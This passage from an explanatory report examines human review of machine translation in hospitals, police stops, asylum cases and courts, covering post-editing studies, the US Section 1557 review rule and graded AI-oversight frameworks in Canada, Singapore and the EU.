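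None of the 12 Vietnamese translations in Wu and colleagues' study counted as potentially harmful, whereas Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 82 per cent of the machine-translated Vietnamese sets. The studies used different systems and definitions of harm. Wu and colleagues also used shorter sets, of 65 to 109 words, while the median length in Seattle was 243. A hospital therefore has to test its own system on its own instructions rather than assume that a published error rate for Vietnamese applies to them.

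### Post-editing in six languages

Neither study tested what happens when a professional corrects the machine's text. Brewster, Tse and colleagues, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, did so with 20 texts from a children's hospital. The texts averaged 75 words, and physicians had written them for individual patients. The researchers compared three versions of each text in six languages:

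- raw output from a November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o
- the same output after post-editing by a professional
- a translation from scratch by a different professional

Twelve professional translators, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, all bilingual, rated the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced. All three groups rated meaning, the risk of clinical harm and overall quality, and the translators also rated completeness and fluency. The table compares the ratings with those for professional translation and gives the average working time per text.

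| Language | Raw output | Overall quality after post-editing | Post-editing, minutes | From scratch, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

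In Armenian, the average overall rating was 2.4 for the raw output, 3.9 after post-editing and 3.6 for the professional translation. Across all six languages, the raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5 per cent of the time and the professional translation 28.4 per cent. Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for translation from scratch, though in Armenian the two took about the same time.

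This is the best evidence so far that professional post-editing can make medical machine translation as good as ordinary professional translation, even when the raw output is poor. Brewster and colleagues do not say whether the post-editors were asked for light or full post-editing. They took 9.5 minutes per 100 English words, almost the same as the full post-editors in the Ottawa library study and about twice as long as the light post-editors. It therefore seems reasonable to count the result as evidence for full post-editing.

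The Somali result is less reassuring. ChatGPT-4o's raw Somali output was among the worst in the study, yet post-editing it took only 3.9 minutes per text, less than half the time spent on Spanish, where the raw output was already good. The translators rated the post-edited Somali lower than the professional version for fluency and for completeness, the rating most likely to reveal a missing sentence. The Armenian post-editing took almost three times as long as the Somali, and the result scored above the professional version. One fast worker could explain the difference, and the Arabic post-editing was also quick but produced a good result. Still, a hospital that saw these times in its own records should ask someone to recheck the Somali.

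The study also can't show that the post-edited texts were safe. Its main results are average ratings, with no count of the dangerous errors that remained. If 19 of 20 texts scored a perfect 5 for clinical harm and one reversed a dose and scored 1, the average would still be 4.8. The raters agreed only moderately in five of the six languages, so some may have missed errors that others saw. "Similar to professional translation" is also a modest standard, because in Seattle between 12 and 59 per cent of the professionally translated sets contained a clinically impactful error.

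For a text about medicines, a hospital should therefore add a separate check of every dose, warning and phone number after the full edit. This would take a minute or two for a 75-word text.

Translation models have improved a lot since 2024, so current ones would probably make fewer of these errors. Better raw output would save post-editors the most work in languages like Armenian.

### Three reasons for a mandatory review

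Since July 2024, US health organisations that receive federal money have had to follow a rule on machine translation. It is part of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these is true:

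- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions usually meet all three conditions. The third depends on how hard the text is to translate, regardless of the harm an error might do. A hospital newsletter explaining how a scanner works would need review because it is technical, even if a mistake in it would hurt nobody.

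Appointment messages are harder to classify. Brewster and colleagues suggest that a hospital could fully automate low-risk tasks such as scheduling, in languages where the system meets strict standards. But a patient who gets the wrong date could miss an operation, so accuracy may well be essential. The hospital could avoid the problem by having a translator check one reminder template and letting software fill in the date.

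The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* sets three conditions for a qualified translator. The person must have shown that they can write and understand both languages. They must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary needed, without changing, leaving out or adding anything. They must also follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. No particular certificate is required, so a bilingual nurse could qualify. But the nurse's own claim to be qualified isn't enough, according to *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule.

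Several cheaper checks therefore don't count as the required review. A physician who knows no Chinese can't meet the requirement by reading a back-translation, even though physicians in an earlier experiment caught many dangerous errors that way. A quality score or a check by a second language model doesn't meet it either.

### The missing definition of "reviewed"

The rule requires the translation to be "reviewed", but it does not require the translator to compare each sentence with the source, correct the errors, keep a record or stay below any error limit. HHS was more specific about an earlier version. The translation industry news site Slator reports that HHS would accept automated translation only if a qualified translator had checked its accuracy and "edited it as needed". The 2024 letter says that review is meant to ensure accuracy, but it also uses the word "proofread", which many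 people would take to mean reading the translation without checking it against the source.

The rule partly fills this gap by requiring language assistance to be "accurate and timely". A hospital that has someone skim a text and then hands out a translation that reverses a dosing instruction has probably broken the rule despite the review. The director of the Office for Civil Rights must also give substantial weight to the nature and importance of the communication when judging compliance, so the required depth of review seems to depend on what the text is for.

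A careful light edit might satisfy the rule, since it also covers the meaning of every sentence, but a stylistic polish sold as "full" post-editing would do nothing to ensure accuracy. A hospital can define the review it requires in its contracts and procedures. For example, the definition could require the translator to compare every sentence with the English, correct every error of meaning, check doses, warnings, names and numbers a second time, and sign the result.

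The 2024 letter also says that when a text needs no review, patients should get a warning that the translation may contain errors. Its description of these texts is confusing because it joins the three conditions with "or". A reader could conclude that a text in simple language is exempt even if it gives a dose. The rule itself requires review if any one of the conditions is met, and the letter says that it does not bind the public.

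### Whether the rule still applies

The rule appears to be still in force in December 2026, though the most recent official evidence is from the summer. Several changes since 2025 could give the opposite impression:

- In March 2025, President Trump signed an order making English the country's official language. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) explains that the order does not by itself change the services of organisations that receive federal money.
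- In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. The translation rule was not among them, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.
- In January 2026, the Office for Civil Rights withdrew several older documents. The 2024 letter on language access is not on the list in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents*.
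- In July 2026, HHS changed its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against discrimination based on race, colour or national origin.

The most important change, in July, ended liability for "disparate impact", where a policy unintentionally puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a hospital policy of giving every patient the same English instructions mainly harms people from other countries. HHS used to be able to act on that effect under Title VI, but now it needs evidence of intentional discrimination.

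The translation rule belongs to a different set of regulations. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says the July change is limited to Title VI. The text of the translation rule also doesn't require anyone to prove intent or compare groups of patients. Compliance depends on whether a qualified translator reviewed the discharge instructions.

An indirect effect is still possible. An opinion article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, argues that Congress built Section 1557 on the disparate-impact model too. If HHS or a court decided that Section 1557 covers only intentional discrimination, hospitals could argue that the duty to review translations goes further than the law allows. Nobody appears to have decided this yet.

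A hospital planning several years ahead shouldn't assume that the review requirement will stay as it is. *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, from the advocacy group National Health Law Program, says that an executive order can't change regulations because changes must go through public consultation. But LeadingAge reports that HHS issued the Title VI change in July 2026 without such a consultation.

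HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the regulations' protections against discrimination based on national origin. In September, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its communication with a deaf patient in the emergency department. That was a disability case, but it shows HHS still acts on failures of communication. There seems to be no announced case about an unreviewed machine translation. Patients are also unlikely to start such a case, because they would have to notice an error in a text whose original they can't read.

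### The argument from delay

The strictest reading of the rule could leave some patients worse off. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more often takes several days, by which time the family has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. For many of the others, the alternative to a roughly checked translation was an English text they could not read well.

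Whether that would help depends on how often the rough version is dangerously wrong. In this invented example, 5 in 100 patients come to harm if they have only the English text, compared with 2 in 100 if they have a correct translation. Of the patients whose translation contains a dangerous error, 50 in 100 come to harm. If a share *e* of the rough translations contain such an error, they do less harm than the English text when

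2 × (1 − *e*) + 50 × *e* < 5, which means *e* < 3 / 48, or about 6 per cent.

If a dangerous error harmed only 10 per cent of the patients who received it, the limit would rise to 37.5 per cent. The Seattle error rates can't be used directly in this formula because they include errors that would only delay care. But the share of the machine's sets that were faulty ranged from 24 per cent in Spanish to 97 per cent in Somali, so one policy for every language would make little sense. The argument from delay is strongest for Spanish and weakest for the languages where professional translators are probably hardest to find.

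Editing also causes less of the delay than it seems to. At the average speed Brewster and colleagues measured, a professional would post-edit a typical Seattle set of 243 words in about 23 minutes and translate it from scratch in about 55. Those times exclude administration and queueing, which must account for most of the days that families wait. A hospital with a post-editor on call could often finish a proper review while the family waits for the medicines. So, at least for common languages, the delay is a better reason to hire a post-editor than to skip the review.

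The rule separately requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, so a family without a written translation isn't left with only an English text they can't read. The interpreter can explain the instructions by phone or video, and the family can repeat the important parts back so that the interpreter can catch misunderstandings before the family leaves. A written text is still valuable because they will forget some of the instructions at home.

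In emergencies, the Office for Civil Rights accepts delay as a reason to use a machine translation before a human has checked it. Its 2024 letter gives the example of an ambulance worker who has to treat someone at once and has no other language help. Using machine translation may then be reasonable while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation afterwards "as soon as practicable". The regulation has explicit emergency exceptions for relying on an untrained adult or a child to interpret, but none for machine translation. A hospital that uses unchecked machine translation in an emergency is therefore relying on a non-binding letter. It would be hard to argue that an ordinary Friday discharge is such an emergency.

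Giving a patient a lightly checked text before the full review would be defensible on these conditions:

- A full review can't be ready before the patient needs the text, and staff record why.
- The hospital has tested the system on its own instructions in that language and found few dangerous errors.
- A qualified translator has already compared the medicines, doses, warning signs and phone numbers with the English. Only a real emergency justifies leaving out this step.
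- An interpreter goes through the text with the patient, who repeats the main instructions.
- The patient gets the English original as well, so that a pharmacist or another doctor can check it.
- A note in the patient's language says that the full review is still to come and gives a number to call.
- A translator finishes the review within a fixed time, such as one working day. If they find a serious error, someone phones the patient that day.

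The phone call is the easiest of these to neglect, but without it the later review would correct the hospital's file and not the patient's copy. The hospital should also count how often it uses the exception, because needing it for half of the Vietnamese discharges would indicate a staffing problem.

Martos and colleagues warn against making assumptions about whether families care more about quality or speed. A parent who has to give the first dose tonight may want whatever translation is available now, while another may prefer to rely on the interpreter and wait a day for a text they can trust. The hospital can ask each family through the interpreter before it prints anything.

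## When a rough translation is used by police, asylum offices and courts

A hospital knows what patients will do with its discharge instructions, but police, asylum offices and courts often work from translations made for another purpose. A clerk puts a message through an app to learn roughly what it says, and later an official treats the result as evidence. After this change of use, the translation needs a higher level of review than its first purpose required, but nobody goes back to provide it.

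In the invented break-even example, full editing was worth its cost when a serious error would cause more than about 1,670 euros of harm. Suppose an office machine-translates a complaint letter only to sort its mail. A mistake wastes perhaps 20 euros of staff time, so raw output is good enough. A year later, a manager uses the same translation to dismiss the employee it names. A mistake could now cost that person 40,000 euros in lost pay, which easily justifies a full edit. But the translation in the file looks the same, and the manager may not know a machine produced it.

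### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. According to The Independent, Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him a few hours later.

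Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and that officers discovered the mistranslation only while questioning the man. The photo in his post had made the error more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before.

No one had reviewed the translation, which is fine for following other people's posts. But someone who reads Arabic should have checked the original before police made an arrest. According to the newspaper Haaretz, which Magid cites, no Arabic-speaking officer did. The check would have taken less than a minute and would not have required a polished translation, because the error was in the meaning.

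### Consent to a search

US courts have had to decide whether a driver can agree to a police search through a translation app. One such case, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), came before the US District Court for the District of Kansas after a state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora over a suspended car registration. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and learned where Cruz-Zamora was going and who owned the car. He later used it to ask permission to search the car, where he found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

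Wolting testified that he had typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and putting that back into the program produced "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora had said yes, but a professional interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times when he said he did not understand a question. The camera had recorded his spoken answers but not the questions on the screen, so nobody could prove what he had agreed to.

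The court ruled that the government could not use the drugs as evidence. It accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. No one reviewed the translation of either kind of question. The use changed during a single conversation, when Wolting went from asking for basic information to asking Cruz-Zamora to give up a legal right.

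The government correctly objected that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter's work either, but an interpreter would have noticed Cruz-Zamora's confusion and could have asked the question another way. Wolting also admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable.

Nobody can post-edit a conversation at the roadside, so the review has to happen before the stop. A request to search a car is much the same every time, so a police force could have one translator write it in Spanish and another check it, then print it on a card that also explains the right to refuse. If this cost 200 euros and officers used the card at 1,000 stops, it would cost 20 cents a stop.

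*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, describes a similar case in Pennsylvania in 2018. A trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates passed a phone back and forth, using Google Translate, which left some long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in the police car but did not use them. In December 2021, the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld a decision to exclude the evidence.

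Courts have sometimes allowed such evidence. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, calls the results mixed and points out that officers can't expect to get an interpreter on demand. In *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), a Texas trooper used almost the same faulty Spanish, but he had first asked in English and pointed to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened it. The federal court allowed the evidence. The cases differed mainly in the signs that the driver had understood, so a police force can't assume that consent through an app will be valid just because one court accepted it.

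The officers in these cases used software from 2018 or earlier, and current systems would probably translate the question correctly. Officers are also starting to use translation built into their equipment. KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) describes an August 2026 stop that went fairly normally with a translating body camera. If such cameras save the translated questions as well as the answers, courts will know what the officer asked. But Cruz-Zamora testified that he did not know he could tell Wolting to stop searching, and a perfect translation of "Can I search the car?" would not have told him.

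A whole service can be at risk of being used for something it wasn't meant for. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) examines a system that translates text messages to 911, the US emergency number. The service was meant to add an option for people who can't easily speak to an interpreter by phone, but a local news report suggested that callers could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters". Someone who believed this might rely on a translation that nobody checks when they could have spoken to an interpreter, who can ask what an unclear word means.

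### Asylum claims and a letter translated by ChatGPT

Asylum officials often compare what applicants say at different times, so a small translation error can look like a lie. An investigation by the news site Rest of World, reposted by The Living Library, describes a woman who told US interviewers that she had gone through a particular event alone. A translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, so it seemed to mention other people. The judge considered the discrepancy serious enough to reject her claim.

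A translation with "we" instead of "I" is good enough for learning roughly what happened to someone, but not for judging their honesty, which can depend on a single pronoun. A translator could have compared the statement with the original before anyone filed it. Failing that, the judge could have asked for the conflicting passage to be checked before treating it as a contradiction.

Respond Crisis Translation, the group that found this error, describes another case in *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*. An asylum seeker had described abuse by "mi jefe", a common colloquial term for one's father. A literal translation, "my boss", would turn violence at home into violence at work. Light post-editing should catch this if the post-editor knows the expression. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that an AI app badly translated the asylum papers of a Brazilian man held in immigration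 detention in California, and that one of the group's translators had worked with him for three years.

Most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from a group that represents translators and helps asylum seekers. The accounts are good evidence that machine translation can damage a claim, but they don't establish how often it does. Asylum files are generally confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the details or count the claims decided by such errors.

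US immigration courts already have a rule that should prevent many of these errors. Anyone who files a document in another language must include an English translation and the translator's signed statement that they are competent and the translation is accurate. In effect, this requires a full review when a private text becomes evidence. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone compared the two texts, and a detained applicant with no money may have only an app and a cellmate's help.

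A British asylum appeal decided in October 2026 had a similar weakness. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a letter from a witness who said he and the appellant had been politically active together in Egypt. The letter ended with an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format", which made the judge suspect a chatbot had written it. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The appellant's solicitors had filed the letter without noticing the offer at the end.

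This letter had more review than the other texts, since a bilingual person had checked its meaning. But the last sentence had no counterpart in the Arabic, and anyone carefully comparing the two versions sentence by sentence would have removed it. That raises some doubt about how closely the daughter checked the rest. Evidence in an asylum appeal should have a full review by a qualified translator who has no interest in the result. The solicitors were the obvious people to arrange this, and they could have seen that something was wrong by reading the letter to the end.

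Nobody argued that the machine translation made the letter less reliable, and the judge did not give the letter less weight because of it. That seems fair, as there was no sign that the translation had changed the meaning. Still, the tribunal learned that ChatGPT had been used only because someone forgot to delete a sentence.

Judges also use translation apps. In 2017, a court in New York used Google Translate to confirm statements in Polish documents because the people who filed them had provided no translation. The court could have ordered them to supply one.

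### What public service staff do, and what their employers tell them

Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 workers in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police. A third had used unedited machine translation at work. İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, adapted the survey for Finland in autumn 2025. Their 449 respondents included 88 police officers. The table gives percentages, and every row after the first covers only respondents who had used machine translation at work.

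| | UK | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Had used it at work | 33 | 82 |
| Used it with or for the public | 78 | 62 |
| Usually decided to use it themselves | 68 | 83 |
| Said their employer recommended it | 15 | 6 |
| Had heard it mentioned in training | 11 | 42 |
| Used a chatbot such as ChatGPT | 10 | 52 |
| Were at least somewhat confident of overcoming language barriers with it | 89 | 95 |

In the first row, the Finnish figure for machine translation use is more than twice the British one, but the gap may come from how the surveys recruited people. İlkılıç and colleagues recruited through a conference, personal contacts and emails to public bodies, so people who already used the tools may have been more likely to answer. The researchers warn that their sample doesn't represent the Finnish public sector. The British figure is probably more reliable because participants didn't know at first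 that the survey was about work, but they all belonged to a paid online panel.

Vieira's breakdown by sector suggests that machine translation use is particularly common in the police. About 55 per cent of the 103 police respondents had used it at work, compared with around 30 per cent in legal services. The police sample is small, so the true share could be some 10 points higher or lower.

The confidence figures are not very reassuring. British staff most often needed Polish, but 93 per cent of the users were native English speakers and few knew any Polish. Most would have had no way to notice if a mistranslation led a suspect to believe that he had to answer a question. Finnish staff were in a somewhat better position because they often translated between Finnish, Swedish and English and could use their own knowledge of those languages, but most could not do the same for Russian, Ukrainian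 or Arabic.

Official guidance seems to have had little effect on some of this use. The National Health Service advises against machine translation in primary care, but many British health staff use it. A nurse told Vieira that staff were advised to call a professional, but that bookings rarely matched when they needed help. In Finland, only five people said they avoided the tools because their employer had forbidden them, and some wanted a secure, approved tool but had none. The Chartered Institute of Linguists, summarising Vieira's research, lists written medical consent forms and medicine doses among the high-risk uses.

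Giving staff an official tool can protect confidential information, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, the Canadian government's translation tool, made many errors in its first six months.

### The US Justice Department's guidance

In July 2025, the US Attorney General sent federal agencies instructions on carrying out President Trump's order making English the official language. The instructions, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), encourage agencies to consider the "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to communicate with people who have limited English. They also ask agencies to consider which programmes they could run only in English.

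The memo does not mention human review. Essential information "should be translated accurately", but agencies can decide how. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) contrasts this with the government's own online guide, which advises agencies to have a competent human translator check all translations. The Justice Department declined to comment when Nextgov asked how it would reduce the risks.

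Agencies are also supposed to add a note saying that English is the official language and that the English version is authoritative. This note mainly protects the agency. Suppose a Spanish notice gives 30 days to appeal and the English original gives 13. A reader who relies on the Spanish misses the deadline, and the note is no help because they can't read the English. Unless the agency also offers an interpreter or a way to challenge the mistake, the reader bears all the risk of a translation error.

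Michael Boyce, who used to run a team of AI specialists at the Department of Homeland Security, told Nextgov that not using AI translation tools also has risks, because fewer people may get any translation. That is a reasonable argument for using AI on a web page about office hours, but it is much weaker for an appeal notice, which an agency can have a translator check once and then send to thousands of people.

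The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* explains that the President's order does not require agencies to end their language services but casts doubt on whether they have to provide them. The National Health Law Program argues that neither the order nor the memo changes the duties of organisations that receive federal money, so hospitals must still follow the health rule on machine translation. But the memo does apply to the courts that hear many asylum claims, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department.

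The US government has suspended or withdrawn some of its older, more detailed instructions. The Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) says the department has suspended the government's language-access website until new guidance is ready. The memo promised a draft within 180 days, or by January 2026. *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) withdrew the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for organisations it funds.

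### Labels, bans and triggers for a new review

An organisation can make a change of use easier to notice by labelling every translation. A useful label gives:

- the original language and where to find the original text
- whether a machine produced the translation
- who reviewed it, if anyone, and whether they compared it with the source
- what the translation is for
- whom to contact before using it for anything else

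For the complaint letter, the label could read "Unchecked machine translation, for sorting mail only. Contact the language office before using it in a decision about anyone."

A ban on listed uses is simpler because staff don't have to judge the risk. The court's distinction in *Cruz-Zamora* would make a good rule for police. Officers would be allowed to use an app to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent, explain someone's rights or take a statement. A ban works best when staff have an alternative, such as a printed card or a telephone interpreter. Without one, an officer on a night shift will probably use the app anyway.

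Companies can ban uses too, though such bans leave gaps. In 2023, OpenAI's policies prohibited using its products for "high-risk government decisionmaking", including in migration and asylum, according to the Taipei Times. Such a ban might not cover a witness who translates his own letter, and it wouldn't apply to other companies' apps.

A trigger is an event that requires a new review. It should be something that staff can recognise without knowing the language:

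| Event | Review required |
|---|---|
| Police want to arrest someone over a translated post | Someone who reads the language checks the original before the arrest |
| An asylum officer sees a contradiction between translated statements | A qualified translator compares both passages with the originals, and the applicant can respond |
| Someone files a translation as evidence | A named, qualified translator compares the whole text with the source |
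| A judge wants to rely on a document with no proper translation | The court orders a full human translation |

In an emergency, police may have to act on a rough translation of a threatening message before a speaker of the language can read the original. If they make an arrest, they should have a speaker check the translation as soon as possible afterwards instead of leaving the suspect to explain any mistake.

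European Union patent law has a trigger of this kind. The unitary patent, available since June 2023, protects an invention in many EU countries at once. Under Council Regulation 1260/2012, machine translations of these patents are for information only and have no legal effect. An engineer in Portugal can use one to get a rough idea of a competitor's invention. If the patent owner then accuses the engineer's company of infringement, the company can demand a full translation into the official language of the country where it is based or where the alleged infringement took place, and the court can demand one in the language it uses.

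The owner pays for the translation, and according to the regulation's preamble, a machine should not produce it. When deciding on damages, the court must consider whether the company, particularly a small one, could reasonably have known it was infringing before it received the translation. Owners therefore have a reason to provide a good translation early.

The drafters also planned for machine translation to improve. During a transitional period, owners must file one full translation with each request for a unitary patent, usually into English if the patent is in French or German. In 2029, six years after the start, independent experts will assess whether machine translation is good enough to end this requirement, which expires in 2035 at the latest. The right to a full translation in a dispute will remain.

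This arrangement handles a change of use well because a dispute is easy to recognise, the person at risk can demand the review, and the party that benefits from the patent pays. It doesn't help a company that misreads a machine translation and spends a year developing a product it can't sell. It also relies on companies having lawyers who know what to ask for. Many asylum seekers have no lawyer and may not know that their file contains a machine translation, so an asylum office should start the review itself.

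### Whether labels work

The cases give some indirect evidence about labels, most of it discouraging. Wolting knew that he was using Google Translate and that an interpreter would be more reliable. The Pennsylvania trooper also knew about his app's limits, or could have guessed them from the bear and the suitcase. Neither would have learned anything new from a label with only the words "machine translation". In the earlier experiment with physicians, many were still ready to give patients dangerous instructions when a label showed the translation's predicted quality.

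The British appeal is more encouraging because the chatbot's leftover sentence served as an accidental label. It led the judge to ask how the witness had produced the letter, and the witness could answer immediately. A deliberate label would probably help in the same way when the reader has the authority to ask questions and someone is available to answer them.

Labels also get lost. An official may copy one sentence from a translation into a report, and a second official may quote the report in a decision. Readers of the decision won't see the warning on the translation's first page. Wagner told the Commission's post-editors to put the label on every page, which helps when pages are photocopied but not when someone copies a sentence into another document.

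Triggers are safer than labels because they still work if the label is lost. A form for asylum decisions could require the name of the translator who checked any passage that counts against the applicant. At the speed of the full post-editors in the Ottawa library study, checking a 200-word passage would take about 19 minutes. Some officials would probably fill in a name without arranging the check, so a supervisor should compare a few of the forms with the translators' records each month.

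## Applying graded review to other AI outputs

An AI summary of an applicant's file can mislead an asylum officer as easily as a bad translation can. Several governments have written rules or guidance on human review of AI, covering far more than translation, and generally ask for more review where an error could do more harm.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. It has four levels:

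| Level | Expected impact | How lasting the effects usually are | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Nothing in the individual case |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | Nothing in the individual case |
| III | High | Ongoing and sometimes hard to reverse | Step in at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and permanent | Step in at set points and make the final decision |

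The Directive has no equivalent of light post-editing. A decision either needs no individual review or needs a human decision-maker. The Directive also doesn't specify how closely that person must look at the evidence, so an officer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds has still made the final decision.

Departments determine their level with a questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A score of up to 25 per cent means Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II and up to 75 per cent Level III. Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department that gets at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions can take 15 per cent off its risk score.

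That deduction can remove the human decision-maker. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 80.75 points, or 48 per cent, which puts it at Level II. Precautions such as consulting the public and protecting personal data may well make the system safer, but they won't help anyone notice that the software has misread a payslip.

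The weights are also odd, because the type of decision and its possible impact account for at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36 per cent. A system with the highest possible score on both would still be at Level II unless it scored about 26 more points on other factors, such as its data and algorithm. A real benefits system would probably get many of those points because it handles a lot of personal information. But departments must choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so knowing little about a system can lower its level.

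In Canada, the federal rules on automated decisions depend on how an AI output is used. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules don't cover an AI summary of a news article for colleagues, but they do cover a summary of a client's information that helps an officer decide on eligibility, although the same program could write both. This applies even if the officer makes the final decision. Departments also have to reassess an existing system if they start using it for a different service or a different group of clients.

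### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance is voluntary. Its general framework of 2020 based the level of human involvement on the probability and severity of harm. In January 2026 the government added a framework for AI agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced as the first of its kind. Agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, such as updating a database or making a payment.

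The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. For example, an error is more likely when an agent can choose its own steps, and more harmful when the agent has access to sensitive data. Under the framework, organisations should require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending a payment, and when an agent does something unusual.

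For example, Dayos, which sells office automation, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the person asking confirms. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
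| 30 per cent | Faulty connections, changes to accounting categories | The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10 per cent | Security changes, new software for live systems | People only |

Dayos counts everything in the first row as fully reversible. That seems right for a password reset that goes to the correct employee. But if the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, the company can withdraw the access but can't make that person forget what they read. Only the person who asked for the action confirms it, and up to two weeks could pass before an auditor can notice the mistake. An organisation copying this scheme should ask whether it can undo the harm as well as the action.

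### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

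One provision resembles full review with a second reviewer. If software identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border control and asylum.

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal alone did not change the law, so the date to use in a contract is the one in the current official text of the Act.

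### Levels without error limits

None of the three sets a limit on errors like the one in a good translation contract:

| | What it fixes in advance | What it leaves open | Limit on errors in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Four levels, the scores for each, and when a person must decide | How thoroughly that person checks | None |
| Singapore | Risk factors to consider and kinds of action that need approval | The levels and who approves | None |
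| EU | What overseers must be able to do, and two people for some identifications | How much of each output they check | No general limit, though developers must declare the system's accuracy |

Canada's percentages measure how risky a system is, not how often its decisions are wrong. A department must monitor outcomes, but the Directive sets no error rate at which the department must stop using the software. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly asks for more formal and robust oversight of high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches elsewhere.

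A single national limit would make little sense, because a mistake about a parking permit does less harm than one about a pension. Translation clients solve the same problem by agreeing a limit for each type of text. A department could do that too, on top of whatever level the law gives it.

### What reviewers catch in AI-drafted messages

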